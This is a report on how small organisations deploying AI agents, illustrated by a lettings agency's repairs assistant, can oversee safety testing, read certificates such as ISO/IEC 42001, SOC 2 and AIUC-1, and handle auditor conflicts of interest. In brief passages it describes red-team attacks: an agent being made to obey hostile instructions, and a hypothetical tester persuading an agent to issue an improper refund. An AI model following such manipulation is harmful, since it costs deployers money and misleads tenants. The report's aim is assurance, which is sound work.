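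If a contractor prepares the safety case (the structured argument that a plant is safe), the licence holder must be able to check the method, data and assumptions, challenge the conclusions, and lead the presentation of the arguments to the regulator. ONR does not expect it to match the contractor's expertise or to be able to carry out the detailed analysis. Inspectors ask how the licence holder decided that it needed outside help, where the specification came from, why it chose that contractor and how it concluded that the work was good enough. They also look for posts that depend on one person and a plan to cover that person's absence.

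Under ONR's graded approach, the amount of oversight can vary with the risk. This makes the rule easier to apply to a lettings agency, whose worst errors could kill a household but would do far less harm than a nuclear accident that contaminated a region.

The rule's evidence for complementarity is what regulators have concluded from experience. ONR says that decisions about using and managing contractors contributed directly to several events, including the fire at the Buncefield oil depot in 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010. It also cites the construction of reactors at Flamanville in France and Olkiluoto in Finland. These cases drew attention because something went wrong, and nobody has counted the sites where weak customers hired good contractors without incident. The cases show that buying expertise does not reliably make up for poor oversight, but they do not show how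 much oversight is enough.

### Four sets of trials

Economists have tested hired help more rigorously in business management, including in four trials that assigned firms to the help at random. *Improving Business Practices and the Boundary of the Entrepreneur* (Anderson and McKenzie, 2022) compared four kinds of help for small firms in Nigeria. *The Impact of Consulting Services on Small and Medium Enterprises* (Bruhn, Karlan and Schoar, 2018) studied consulting in Mexico, and *Improving Management with Individual and Group-Based Consulting* (Iacovone, Maloney and McKenzie, 2020) studied it among makers of car parts in Colombia. Nicholas Bloom and others ran an earlier trial in Indian textile firms, which is listed in the Innovation Growth Lab's database of business trials.

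| Country | Firms | Help | Cost | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 753, with 2–15 workers | Training, consulting, or a subsidy to hire a specialist or an outside firm | $4,000 per firm for consulting, about $2,000 for each of the others | Outsourcing raised profits by $98 a month |
| Mexico | 432, with 14 workers on average | Four hours of consulting a week for a year | $11,856 per firm | 57% more employees over the next five years |
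| Colombia | 159, with 58 workers on average | Consulting, alone or in small groups | About $29,000 per firm alone, $10,500 in a group | Management scores rose by 8–10 percentage points |
| India | 17, with 100–1,000 workers | 781 hours of consulting per plant | $75,000 per plant at a discount | Productivity rose by 17% |

The Nigerian trial is the most direct comparison of teaching owners to do a job with hiring someone to do it. Owners in the training group received 25 hours of lessons online and 12 days in person, and those in the consulting group received 88 hours of individual advice. The insourcing group received a subsidy to recruit a full-time marketing or accounting worker. The outsourcing group received a subsidy to hire a professional firm, whose specialist typically came one day a week. According to VoxDev's *Specialised hiring and entrepreneurial success* (2021), trainers and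 consultants largely tell owners how to do a job, while the hired specialists do it.

Training had no significant effect on the 41 business practices the researchers measured, about half of which they could verify themselves. The specialists raised the use of marketing and digital marketing practices by 8 to 10 percentage points after two years. The World Bank's *Teach a man to fish and maybe he'll catch something* reports that outsourcing and consulting also significantly increased sales, profits and employment. The estimate for insourcing was too imprecise to show whether it worked as well as those two or had no effect. Outsourcing increased profits by $98 a month, which covered the subsidies in just over a year.

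An owner can therefore gain from marketing expertise without acquiring it, which is evidence that hired expertise can replace the owner's own. But nearly all the owners had been to college or university, so the trial provides little evidence about buyers with no relevant background. The researchers had planned for 2,000 firms but got 753, too few to show whether some kinds of owner gained more than others. The benefit also depended on continuing to pay for the specialists. Firms kept at least a third of them after the subsidy ended, and the rest may have taken their skills with them.

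In India, consultants diagnosed problems at every plant and recommended changes. This took an average of 273 hours at each control plant. They then spent four months helping only the treated plants put the advice into practice. The treated plants adopted more than twice as many of the recommended practices, cut quality defects by about a third and raised annual profits by about $325,000. Firms that received only the diagnosis rarely adopted the more complex practices, such as daily quality meetings or clearly assigned responsibilities.

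A red-team report resembles the diagnosis in the Indian study. If the study's result also holds here, an agency that receives a list of faults will fix the easy ones and leave those that require several people to change how they work. That would be consistent with the low repair rates for serious faults in AI systems, though dependence on vendors may explain much of the low rates.

The Indian firms kept some of what they learned. Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) returned nine years after the trial for *Do Management Interventions Last* and found that the original plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. But those plants were still well ahead of the control plants, and many practices had spread to other plants in the same firms. Managers leaving and directors not having time were among the reasons most often given for dropping a practice. Both are serious risks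 in a firm where one person looks after the AI system.

In the Mexican programme, consultants helped owners to set goals, keep accounts and plan. It lasted only a year because its funding ran out, but its effect on employment continued for five years afterwards. The estimate of 57% more employees is imprecise, and the gains in profit after the first year were small and depended on the statistical method. Bruhn and colleagues also cite a trial in which individual consulting for very small firms lowered performance at first and had no effect in the long run.

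In a Colombian study, consultants diagnosed every firm, including the control firms. They spent two full-time weeks in each and assessed 141 practices, according to the Innovation Growth Lab. Some firms then received individual consulting, while others worked with consultants in groups of three to eight firms. The groups did at least as well for about a third of the price. Progress within a group was associated with how much the group as a whole learned, not with how good its best member was, so the firms were probably working things out together.

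The effects of group consulting had not faded after eight to ten years. *Group Consulting Continues to Benefit Firms after a Decade* (Iacovone, McKenzie and Maloney) used administrative records to follow the firms and found that group consulting had raised sales and profits by about 50%. Firms that had individual consulting also seemed to do better than the controls, but the difference was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

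Colombia is also the only one of the four with a published comparison close to the test of complementarity. In the World Bank's *The large and sustained impacts of Group Consulting on firm performance*, McKenzie reports that among the quarter of firms that were worst managed at the start, 62% of the control firms were still operating, compared with 92% of those in the consulting groups. The weakest firms gained the most, as substitution predicts. However, a quarter of a 53-firm group is about 13 firms, so the gap amounts to roughly four survivors, which could be chance. Well-managed firms also had less room to improve, because most would have survived anyway.

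In all four trials, someone other than the firm did much of the intelligent customer's job. The Nigerian project screened the specialists for quality and gave firms a list to choose from. In Mexico, a state training institute rejected two of the 11 consulting firms that applied, because of poor references, and monitored the rest throughout the year. In Colombia, the government chose the provider, and in India, researchers closely supervised the consultants. The trials show that firms can benefit from expertise they lack when a competent organisation picks the expert and checks the work, but a lettings agency searching online for an AI tester has no such help.

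### Why rare failures are different

Buyers of marketing get quick feedback. If a specialist rebuilds a shop's website and nobody visits it, the owner will know within weeks and can hire someone else. Owners can therefore judge marketing by its results and get by without marketing skills of their own.

When failures are rare, results provide very little information. Suppose that 100 of the assistant's 20,000 conversations a year concern gas, that it mishandles one in 12 of them, and that one in 50 of those mishandled conversations leads to an injury. The agency could expect one injury every six years. If a good tester and a good repair prevent nine-tenths of these, the expected interval rises to 60 years. The chance of no injury in any single year is 85% without the repair and 98% with it. The agency would need 18 years without an injury to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one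 in six years, and it would have replaced the assistant several times by then.

A deployer would therefore struggle to tell an incompetent tester from a good one before most contracts end. The market evidence from Nigeria does not carry over to safety testing either. Firms that kept a marketing specialist at their own expense had presumably seen some benefit, but a deployer may renew a safety test because nothing bad has happened, when probably nothing bad would have happened without the test.

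Firms misjudge even their ordinary management, where results eventually show in the accounts. Iacovone and colleagues compared independent ratings of firms' management with the managers' own ratings, on a five-point scale. Colombian firms averaged 2.50, but their managers rated them 3.76 on average. In the United States, the averages were 3.32 and 3.57. If small deployers are as mistaken about their AI systems, those that most need a tester may be the least likely to hire one.

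Another difference is that the firms in the trials kept the profits from better management, whereas a tenant suffers most of the harm from a missed gas leak. An owner who would happily spend an hour a week on marketing may resent spending it on a risk that falls mostly on others. When a manager leaves, firms probably also drop the practices without a visible return first, so safety practices may disappear faster than those of the Indian firms, which lost half their practices in nine years.

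Other findings apply better to safety. Help with implementation worked better than a diagnosis alone because it got people to change their routines, and that is as hard for safety as for stock control. The results also apply fairly well to the assistant's common mistakes, such as duplicate bookings and wrong bills, because tenants complain about them.

Organisations can also get feedback on rare harms by checking for the errors that precede them. The agency in the example would wait years for an injury, but it would mishandle about eight gas reports a year. A repairs manager with no expertise in AI who read all 100 gas conversations each year, about two a week, would probably notice the first mishandled report within a couple of months.

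For rare harms, then, it is safer to assume that hired expertise complements a buyer's own knowledge rather than replacing it. A buyer who cannot judge the tester by results has to judge the work itself, which takes some knowledge. Nothing in the trials or in ONR's guide suggests that the buyer needs to be a specialist.

### The least the agency has to keep

The table applies ONR's account of an intelligent customer to the lettings agency and adds the tasks that follow a test. The hours are estimates, based partly on figures from earlier sections. They assume one full test in the first year, smaller ones afterwards, and an assistant that fails in 1% of its 20,000 conversations.

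| Duty | Who | Hours, first year | Hours, later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log complaints and changes, and decide when to call a tester | Repairs manager | 6 | 6 |
| Describe the use and list the worst mistakes | Repairs manager | 14 | 4 |
| Choose the tester and settle access, transcripts and retests | Director | 12 | 4 |
| Supply old repair requests and agree the right answers | Repairs manager and a colleague | 20 | 8 |
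| Answer the tester's questions and look at early results | Repairs manager | 6 | 3 |
| Read the report, try some of the failures, choose repairs, press the vendor and check the retest | Repairs manager and director | 22 | 14 |
| Read flagged conversations and every gas report | Repairs manager | 46 | 46 |
| Rerun the short test set after changes and each quarter | Deputy | 12 | 18 |
| Train the deputy and keep handover notes | Repairs manager | 8 | 4 |
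| Review open faults every three months | Director | 6 | 6 |
| Total | | 152 | 113 |

The first-year total is about three hours a week, or roughly a tenth of a full-time job. Describing the use, supplying the test data and answering questions take 40 hours of the year's total, within the range of eight to 50 that deployers spent in Singapore. The largest item, reading flagged conversations, is also the least certain. Its estimate of 46 hours a year is based on one minute for each flagged conversation and ten more for each real failure. If the assistant failed in 3% of conversations, the reading would take about 112 hours, and the total would rise to about 218.

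An outside adviser could draft the description, read the report with the manager or run the short test set. To count as part of the agency's own capability in ONR's sense, the adviser would have to know the agency's business and work to its rules, and should have no stake in the tester or the vendor. The agency must still decide which errors are tolerable and keep the authority to switch off the assistant's handling of gas reports. Whoever is on call on a Saturday night needs to have that authority.

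The director can use the inspectors' method to check whether the arrangement works, by questioning the repairs manager without the tester in the room. The manager should be able to explain why the test covered these harms, what it left out, which faults are still open, and what would make the agency turn the assistant off. If the manager has to ring the tester for the answers, the agency lacks the competence to use the tester's report.

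An agency that cannot spare three hours a week can apply the graded approach to the assistant itself by giving it less to do. If the assistant only records repair details, shows the gas emergency number at the top of every conversation and leaves all bookings to staff, far fewer things can go wrong and the agency has much less to supervise.

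## What AI certificates and attestations examine

Before paying for its own test, a deployer can read the certificates and reports its supplier already has, which takes time but no money. The lettings agency's vendor might hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. It might have a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls. Or it might hold a certificate under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that a start-up launched in 2025. The assessors look at different things in each case, though sales staff tend to present all of these as proof that a product is safe.

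| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessor examines | How the organisation manages AI | Controls over a service company's systems and data | A particular AI agent and the controls around it |
| Who does it | A certification body, ideally an accredited one | A licensed accountant | The company behind the standard tests the agent, and an auditor checks the evidence |
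| How often | Full audit every three years, with smaller yearly visits | Usually every year | Tests at least every three months, audit every year |
| What the supplier receives | A certificate | A report with an opinion and a list of exceptions | A certificate and a report |

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the management of AI

An organisation that adopts ISO/IEC 42001 has to set an AI policy, make people responsible for it, assess risks and effects on others, and correct what goes wrong. Together these form a management system, the rules and routines by which the organisation runs its AI work. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* stresses that a certificate applies to this system, not to anyone's personal competence.

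The organisation first decides which activities the management system will cover. It then records in a "statement of applicability" which of 38 listed controls it uses and why it left out the rest. The certifier usually reviews the documents first, then returns to see whether staff follow them. According to *Volume IX · ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2026), an online guide to the standard, smaller surveillance audits follow in the next two years and a full recertification in the third.

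An auditor at the agency's vendor might pick a recent change to the assistant's instructions, ask who approved it, and check that the approval came before the release. But if nobody at the vendor listed a missed gas leak as a risk, the auditor could find every procedure in order even if the assistant responds to a reported leak by booking a visit for the following Thursday.

ISO/IEC 42006, which governs the bodies that certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001, has fairly strict rules on certifiers' independence. India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces parts of the standard in its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026). A certifier may not give a client company-specific advice, recommend particular solutions for the client's AI systems or carry out the client's internal audits, even under another name. In September 2025, UKAS had seven certifiers close to accreditation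 for this work and 12 more in a second group. One of the seven, BSI, now lists accreditation from UKAS and from American and Dutch bodies in its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

The agency learns from a valid certificate that somebody at the vendor is responsible for AI risks and that an outsider reviews the arrangements every year. It does not learn how often the assistant is wrong, or even whether the certificate covers the assistant. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* notes that the standard is open to organisations that use AI as well as to those that develop or provide it. A vendor's certificate could therefore cover only its own staff's use of AI for writing code.

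### SOC 2 and the accountant's opinion

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria that licensed accountants use in SOC 2 assessments of a company's controls over its information systems (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Every SOC 2 assessment covers security, and the supplier chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy, or "processing integrity", which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately.

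In a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, typically three to 12 months. If the supplier requires that former staff lose access within a day, the accountant might take 25 people who left during the period and check when each account closed. Type 2 reports list these tests and any exceptions. A supplier can get a clean opinion despite exceptions if the accountant thinks they did not undermine the controls as a whole.

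The accountant's report also names the supplier's own suppliers and shows which ones the accountant examined. The developer of the underlying model may well be among those left out. A separate section lists controls that customers must operate themselves, such as removing access for their own former staff. If nobody at the agency reads that list, some of the controls that the accountant's opinion depends on may not be in place.

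The agency can learn a good deal from a SOC 2 Type 2 report about who at the vendor can access tenants' details and how the vendor approves software changes. But the report contains almost no evidence about whether the assistant answers correctly, because SOC 2 does not cover the risks specific to AI agents.

The AICPA is revising SOC 2 and is taking comments on new criteria until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). It has also proposed changes to how reports describe the supplier's system (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). A clearer description would help buyers tell whether the accountant examined the product they use.

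### AIUC-1 and the testing of agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Its founders include an early Anthropic employee and a former chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Goldman (2025) reported in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that the company offers a standard, audits against that standard, and insurance for harm caused by certified agents.

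The standard has more than 50 controls in six areas. The examples below come from Why You Should Join, a newsletter that promotes start-ups to job-seekers, and from CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*.

| Area | Example of a requirement | What it could mean for the lettings assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Prevent leaks of personal data | It keeps a neighbour's phone number private |
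| Security | Run a red-teaming programme on a fixed schedule | Pranksters find it harder to order call-outs |
| Safety | Prevent harmful and out-of-scope replies | It does not insult tenants or give medical advice |
| Reliability | Have a third party test for invented facts at least every three months | It does not make up a rule on who pays |
| Accountability | Keep logs and tell users that they are talking to an AI | The agency can trace a bad booking |
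| Society | Implement or document guardrails against cyber-attacks and catastrophic misuse | Very little |

AIUC marks each requirement as mandatory or optional and sets how often an auditor must check it. Two certified agents may therefore have met different optional requirements. A supplier can meet some requirements with paperwork because they are worded "implement or document". AIUC updates the standard every quarter, and its January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added controls for voice agents.

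*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the certification process. Joe Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm that AIUC authorised as an auditor. After agreeing which agent to assess, AIUC's staff look for gaps in the supplier's policies and technical safeguards, then work with the supplier to close them. AIUC next attacks the agent to see whether it invents facts, leaks data, misuses its tools or obeys hostile instructions. Finally, the auditor reviews the evidence. Most suppliers take four to ten weeks to complete the process. According to Schellman (2026), AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while the auditor collects evidence and writes the report.

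AIUC's tests draw on scenarios based on real incidents. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* puts the number of scenarios at more than 5,000 but says that many are variations on the same attack. A particular agent can face far fewer tests. KPMG (2026), for example, reported just over 900 tests of its platform aIQ Capture. A buyer learns more from the number of tests and failures for each risk than from the total.

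Deployers may benefit most from the requirement that suppliers repair the faults that tests uncover. *Why You Should Join* describes a hypothetical case in which a tester persuades a customer-service agent to issue an improper refund. The supplier adds a policy check and requires a person to approve large refunds, and AIUC repeats the failed cases until the agent passes. Cobalt's customers left most of the serious faults in their AI applications unrepaired, so making the certificate conditional on repairs could strengthen the weakest step in the process, which is repair.

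A certificate lasts 12 months, as long as the agent goes through technical tests at least every three months. Mindgard found no published rule on what happens after a failed retest, such as how long the supplier has to fix the fault or whether its customers hear about it.

Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, from a company with a certified customer-service agent, advises buyers to ask for the full report and not just the badge, because a certificate usually covers particular products. Other AIUC-1 holders include the legal software company Harvey and the coding companies Cursor and Lovable. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, holds AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and a SOC 2 Type 2 report. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the accounting software company BlackLine was certified in November. The Cloud Security Alliance has added AIUC-1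 to its public register of assessments, where buyers can look up suppliers.

Nearly all of these companies sell to other businesses, so a small deployer will mostly come across AIUC-1 as a certificate its supplier holds. Large buyers have shaped the standard through a consortium of more than 250 security leaders from Fortune 1000 companies. These buyers have good reason to care about leaked data and embarrassing replies, as the agency does, but probably less reason than the agency has to care about repairs.

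In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC launched a joint product, which The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1 for AI agents. Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The combination makes sense because a prankster can misuse the lettings assistant through a clever message or a stolen staff password, and each standard deals mainly with one of these. But the combined test still leaves out the agency's house rules, and a buyer should ask whether AIUC or someone else ran the technical part.

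### Zeltser's objections and AIUC's reply

Lenny Zeltser, a security executive who has written about compliance certificates for years, welcomes AIUC-1 as useful evidence that somebody tested controls specific to agents. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, however, he raises three objections to how it works.

AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the supplier decides what counts as one, which agent to submit, and which tools and data to include. The lettings agency's supplier could submit a version that only answers questions and leave out the version that books contractors.

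The supplier also chooses and pays its auditor. Auditors compete for repeat business, and Zeltser thinks promises of fast and easy audits have already damaged SOC 2's credibility. A lenient auditor could still approve weak paperwork, but AIUC's own role in testing limits this problem because the auditor does not run the attacks.

His most serious objection is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and also sells insurance that depends on them. He compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when debt issuers paid the agencies that rated their debt. According to Sigman, AIUC also helps suppliers prepare for its own tests, which accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers are not allowed to do for their clients. That help probably leads to more repairs, but it gives AIUC another reason to want the agent to pass.

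AIUC's founders answer that selling insurance gives the company a reason to keep its standards strict, since losses on certified agents would hurt it. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a podcast whose host has invested in AIUC, they argue that insurers must avoid lax standards because they pay when something goes wrong, and must also avoid pointless requirements because nobody would buy their policies.

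The strength of this reply depends on how much of a loss AIUC bears. Why You Should Join says that a partner insurer, not AIUC, issues the policies, which have limits of up to $50 million. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, cites press reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. On this account, AIUC prices the risk and earns commission on the premiums, possibly with a bonus when claims are low, while the insurer pays the claims. A bad certification decision would then cost AIUC part of its commission, not the full loss.

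A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose AIUC is unsure whether to certify an agent. Leniency brings in the supplier's fee, but it also has an expected cost:

cost to AIUC of leniency = chance that the supplier buys insurance × AIUC's share of each loss × expected extra claims

Suppose, using invented figures, that the fee is $40,000 a year and leniency is expected to add $200,000 in claims. If every certified supplier bought insurance and AIUC paid all the claims, leniency would cost it $200,000, and it would have good reason to be strict. If half the suppliers bought insurance and each dollar of claims cut AIUC's commission by ten cents, leniency would cost it $10,000, a quarter of the fee. AIUC would also risk its reputation and its relationship with the insurer, which could easily be worth more than one fee, but the rating agencies also had reputations to lose.

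AIUC already has some of the evidence that would test the reply. It could publish the proportion of its income that falls when claims rise, the number of certified agents that have insurance, and the number of agents that failed a test, withdrew or lost a certificate. If almost no agents fail, either suppliers fix every fault first or the standard is low. The number of faults found and fixed during certification would help to show which.

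Claims data would be more convincing, because they would show whether agents that did well in the tests went on to cause fewer losses. Collecting enough may take years. If 100 insured agents produce five claims a year, comparing the 50 with the best test results to the other 50 might come down to two claims against three. A quicker check would be for a testing firm with no stake in AIUC to attack a random sample of certified agents, using scenarios that neither AIUC nor the suppliers had seen.

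### Whether certified organisations do better

No study yet seems to have examined whether organisations with any of these three documents cause less harm with AI. But researchers have studied older management-system standards for decades. The best comparison for safety is OHSAS 18001, a workplace health and safety management standard that ISO 45001 has since replaced.

Certified workplaces could have fewer injuries than others because safer workplaces are more likely to seek a certificate (selection) or because certification makes workplaces safer (an effect). If uncertified workplaces have five injuries a year for every 100 workers throughout, while certified ones go from four before certification to 3.2 afterwards, the final gap is 1.8, but 1.0 of that existed before certification. Comparing only the final figures would make the certificate's effect look more than twice as large as the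 actual 0.8.

In *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (2024), Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel linked certification records to injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and compared certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones before and after certification. They found that workplaces with fewer injuries were more likely to get certified, and that certification then reduced injury and illness cases by about 20%. Certification was not random, so a new manager who cared about safety could have brought about both the certificate and the improvement. Even so, this is much better evidence than a simple comparison of certified and uncertified firms.

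An agency choosing between two vendors can benefit from either selection or effect, because it only needs the certificate to show which vendor is safer. But an agency that asks its existing vendor to get certified benefits only if certification makes that vendor safer.

The result may not carry over fully to AI. OHSAS 18001 deals directly with injuries, which managers can see and which many American employers must record. A vendor's managers may never hear that the assistant mishandled a gas report, so a system for learning from mistakes would have less information to use. Certification can also help a firm without reducing harm. Levine and Toffel (2010) compared Californian employers that adopted ISO 9001, a quality management standard, with similar firms that did not. The adopters were more likely to survive and grew faster, and their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs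 did not fall. ISO 9001 is not a safety standard, so this doesn't mean it failed, but it suggests that a well-run company is not necessarily a safe one.

Certified firms also vary around that average. Some adopt a standard mainly on paper, writing procedures for the auditor while staff work as before. Boiral (2007) found much of this behaviour in Canadian organisations certified under ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. Aravind and Christmann (2011) found that plants with the same certificate differed in how thoroughly they implemented the standard, and that the thorough ones had better environmental results. A customer could not have told from the certificate alone which plants were thorough.

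Customers seem to have some influence over how thoroughly suppliers follow a standard. In a study of certified firms in China, Christmann and Taylor (2006) found that suppliers followed ISO 9000 standards more thoroughly when their customers monitored them and might penalise failures. A 40-person agency is unlikely to have much power to penalise a software vendor, but it can ask for the report and question its contents. A vendor that gets the same questions from many small customers has a reason to prepare proper answers.

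### Reading the vendor's certificate

Suppose that in early December 2026 the agency asks its vendor whether the assistant is safe, and the vendor replies with an AIUC-1 badge. The agency's director asks for the report behind it. Zeltser advises buyers to identify the agent, tools, model versions and data flows that the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. The director compares each of these with what the agency uses. The details of the report below are invented.

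| Item | In the report | At the agency | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Tenant assistant, website chat | Website chat and, since August, WhatsApp | Nobody has tested the WhatsApp version |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 since 24 November | The results describe a different model |
| Tools | Look up a tenancy, open a repair ticket | Also books contractors and spends up to £300 | The riskiest actions are out of scope |
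| Rules and data | The vendor's sample house rules | The agency's own rules and contractors | The rule about gas is untested |
| Dates | Certificate issued 20 March, last retest 15 September | In use every day | The next retest is due by 15 December |
| Exceptions | 4 of 120 attempts to open a false ticket succeeded, and all four failed after a repair | Tickets now lead to bookings | A false ticket can now cost money |

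Nothing in the report is false, and the certificate is valid until March. But the change of model alone means none of the report's results describe the assistant tenants are using. The vendor had little choice, because Anthropic was retiring Sonnet 4.5.

The exception also needs checking, because all four attacks could fail by chance after the repair. If each still had a one-in-three chance of working, all four would fail about 20% of the time, (2/3)⁴. The director should ask how many times AIUC repeated each attack and whether it also tried new wordings.

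The vendor also sends a SOC 2 Type 2 report for the year to 30 September. The opinion is clean, but the accountant found that two of 25 sampled software changes (8%) had gone live without approval. The 95% confidence interval for the rate among all changes is about 1% to 26%. Since an unapproved change could alter how the assistant treats gas reports, the agency should ask what the two changes were. The report does not cover the company that hosts the model. It also requires customers to check every quarter which of their staff can edit the house rules, and nobody at the agency has done this.

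Finally, the vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers "development of property management software" at its Manchester office. It does not cover the support team in another city, which edits the assistant's instructions for each customer. The director can confirm with the certifier that the certificate is current and ask the vendor for its statement of applicability.

The documents still have some value. Someone attacked an earlier version of the assistant and made the vendor fix what they found, and an accountant checked who could reach tenants' data. The agency therefore has less reason to spend its own money on testing for leaked phone numbers than on testing repairs. It can put the rest into one email to the vendor:

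- Will the December retest use Sonnet 5.5, with booking and spending switched on?
- Will it cover WhatsApp?
- What happens to the certificate if the assistant fails, and will customers hear about it?
- Which optional requirements did the vendor leave out?
- Who approves changes to our instructions, and will we get notice of them?

The agency should run its own short test set on the new model without waiting for the answers.

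## Who pays the auditor, and what that does to the findings

The lettings agency's vendor chose and paid the assessors behind all three of the documents it sent. This creates the conflict of interest that Zeltser criticised in AIUC-1. The conflict is weaker when the agency hires its own tester, because the agency wants to hear about faults, unless it mainly wants a clean report to show landlords. But the agency can't easily tell a careful tester from a careless one.

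### Why buyers go by price and speed

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) describes what can happen when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. Sellers of used cars know which ones are bad ("lemons" in American slang) and buyers do not, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price. As they withdraw, the average car gets worse and buyers offer less, until in the extreme case only lemons are for sale.

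The same could happen with tests of the lettings assistant. Suppose a thorough test costs a firm £12,000 and is worth £18,000 to the agency, while a superficial one costs £2,000 and is worth £3,000 (all invented figures). If half the sellers are thorough and the agency cannot tell which, a test is worth £10,500 to it on average, and it will not pay more. Thorough firms would lose money at that price, so they leave the market. The agency can then buy only superficial tests, at £3,000 or less, although both it and a thorough firm would have gained from a deal at £15,000. On these numbers, thorough firms can stay only if they make up at least 60% of sellers.

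Akerlof also named institutions that can prevent this, including guarantees, brand names and licences. Without them, a buyer compares what it can see, mostly price and delivery date.

Before any scandal broke, accountants saw something like this in the market for SOC 2, their report on a service company's controls. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, published in February 2026, describes dozens of software vendors that promise "compliance" within weeks or even hours and dominate online search results. Most of these vendors are not accounting firms, so they send their customers to firms that can sign the report. Terry O'Brien of Schellman said he had compared five reports from one source and found them the same except for the client's logo. Sean Linton of the accounting firm EisnerAmper said that mid-sized firms face intense pressure on fees. Both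 men work for firms that lose business to cheaper rivals, so they are not neutral. The vendors say their tools make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient, and the accountants accept that collecting evidence automatically saves work.

Many buyers want the report only because a customer's contract requires one. These buyers have little reason to pay more for a better report if the customer accepts a cheaper one.

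### When leniency pays

An assessor that overlooks a fault keeps a satisfied client but risks someone finding out. Leniency pays when:

R > p × F

An assessor that cared only about money would be strict only if p × F exceeded R, where R is the value of the repeat business that strictness would lose, p is the chance that someone detects leniency, and F is the penalty if they do. With $30,000 of repeat business and a $200,000 penalty, p would have to be above 15% (30,000 ÷ 200,000). Many assessors also care about doing the job properly, so this condition describes the pressure on them and doesn't predict what each will do.

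R, the assessor's expected loss from failing a client, depends on how easily the client can go elsewhere. If a client that fails has only a 50% chance of leaving, the expected loss is $15,000 and the threshold falls to 7.5%. If a dozen rivals would pass the same client, the assessor can expect to lose the full $30,000.

R can also be much larger than one client's fees. The AICPA, the accountants' body behind SOC 2, warned its members in Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* in April 2026 about arrangements with software vendors that refer clients to them. Suppose a vendor sends an accounting firm 50 clients a year, each paying $5,000, and would stop if the firm started failing them. The firm then has $250,000 a year at stake, and the same $200,000 penalty would not outweigh that even if detection were certain.

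The AICPA's list of risky terms shows how much control such a vendor can gain. Some vendors sell the examination as part of a package and set the auditor's fee themselves. Others set fixed deadlines, claim a right to sit in on the auditor's talks with the client, or charge the auditor for access to the evidence. Under the AICPA's ethics code, an accountant who can't reduce a serious threat to independence to an acceptable level must decline the engagement or withdraw from it.

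### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pay comes from audits of industrial pollution in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment run with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat. Certain plants there had to submit a yearly pollution audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

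The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 of these plants to a new system. Instead of letting these plants pick their auditors, the project assigned them at random. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, and independent technical staff returned to the plants to recheck about a fifth of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were. The other plants carried on as before.

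Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but the researchers' own measurements put the share at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. If all the plants that auditors failed really were over the limit, about 56% of the plants they passed were over it too (52 of every 93), so a clean audit gave a reader almost no information about the plant.

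Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so differences between auditors don't fully explain the result. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings, and most of the fall came from the heaviest polluters. Better reports thus led to less harm, which few studies of auditing have been able to show.

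The new system changed both sides of the leniency condition. Random assignment and central payment meant an auditor had no repeat business to protect, and the rechecks raised the chance of detection. Because these changes were made together, the trial cannot show how much each contributed. The system also depended on a regulator with the power to punish plants that failed. A lettings assistant has no such regulator, although the agency can act on a bad report by switching off part of the service. Rechecks should be easier for AI than for chimneys, since a second tester can resend the same messages without a site visit.

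### Competition, familiarity and training

More competition can make assessors worse if their customers want a pass, though governments that want better assurance often hope for a larger market with more firms. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel studied 28 million vehicle-emissions tests at more than 11,000 testing stations in New York State. The state restricted what stations could charge, so they had little room to compete on price.

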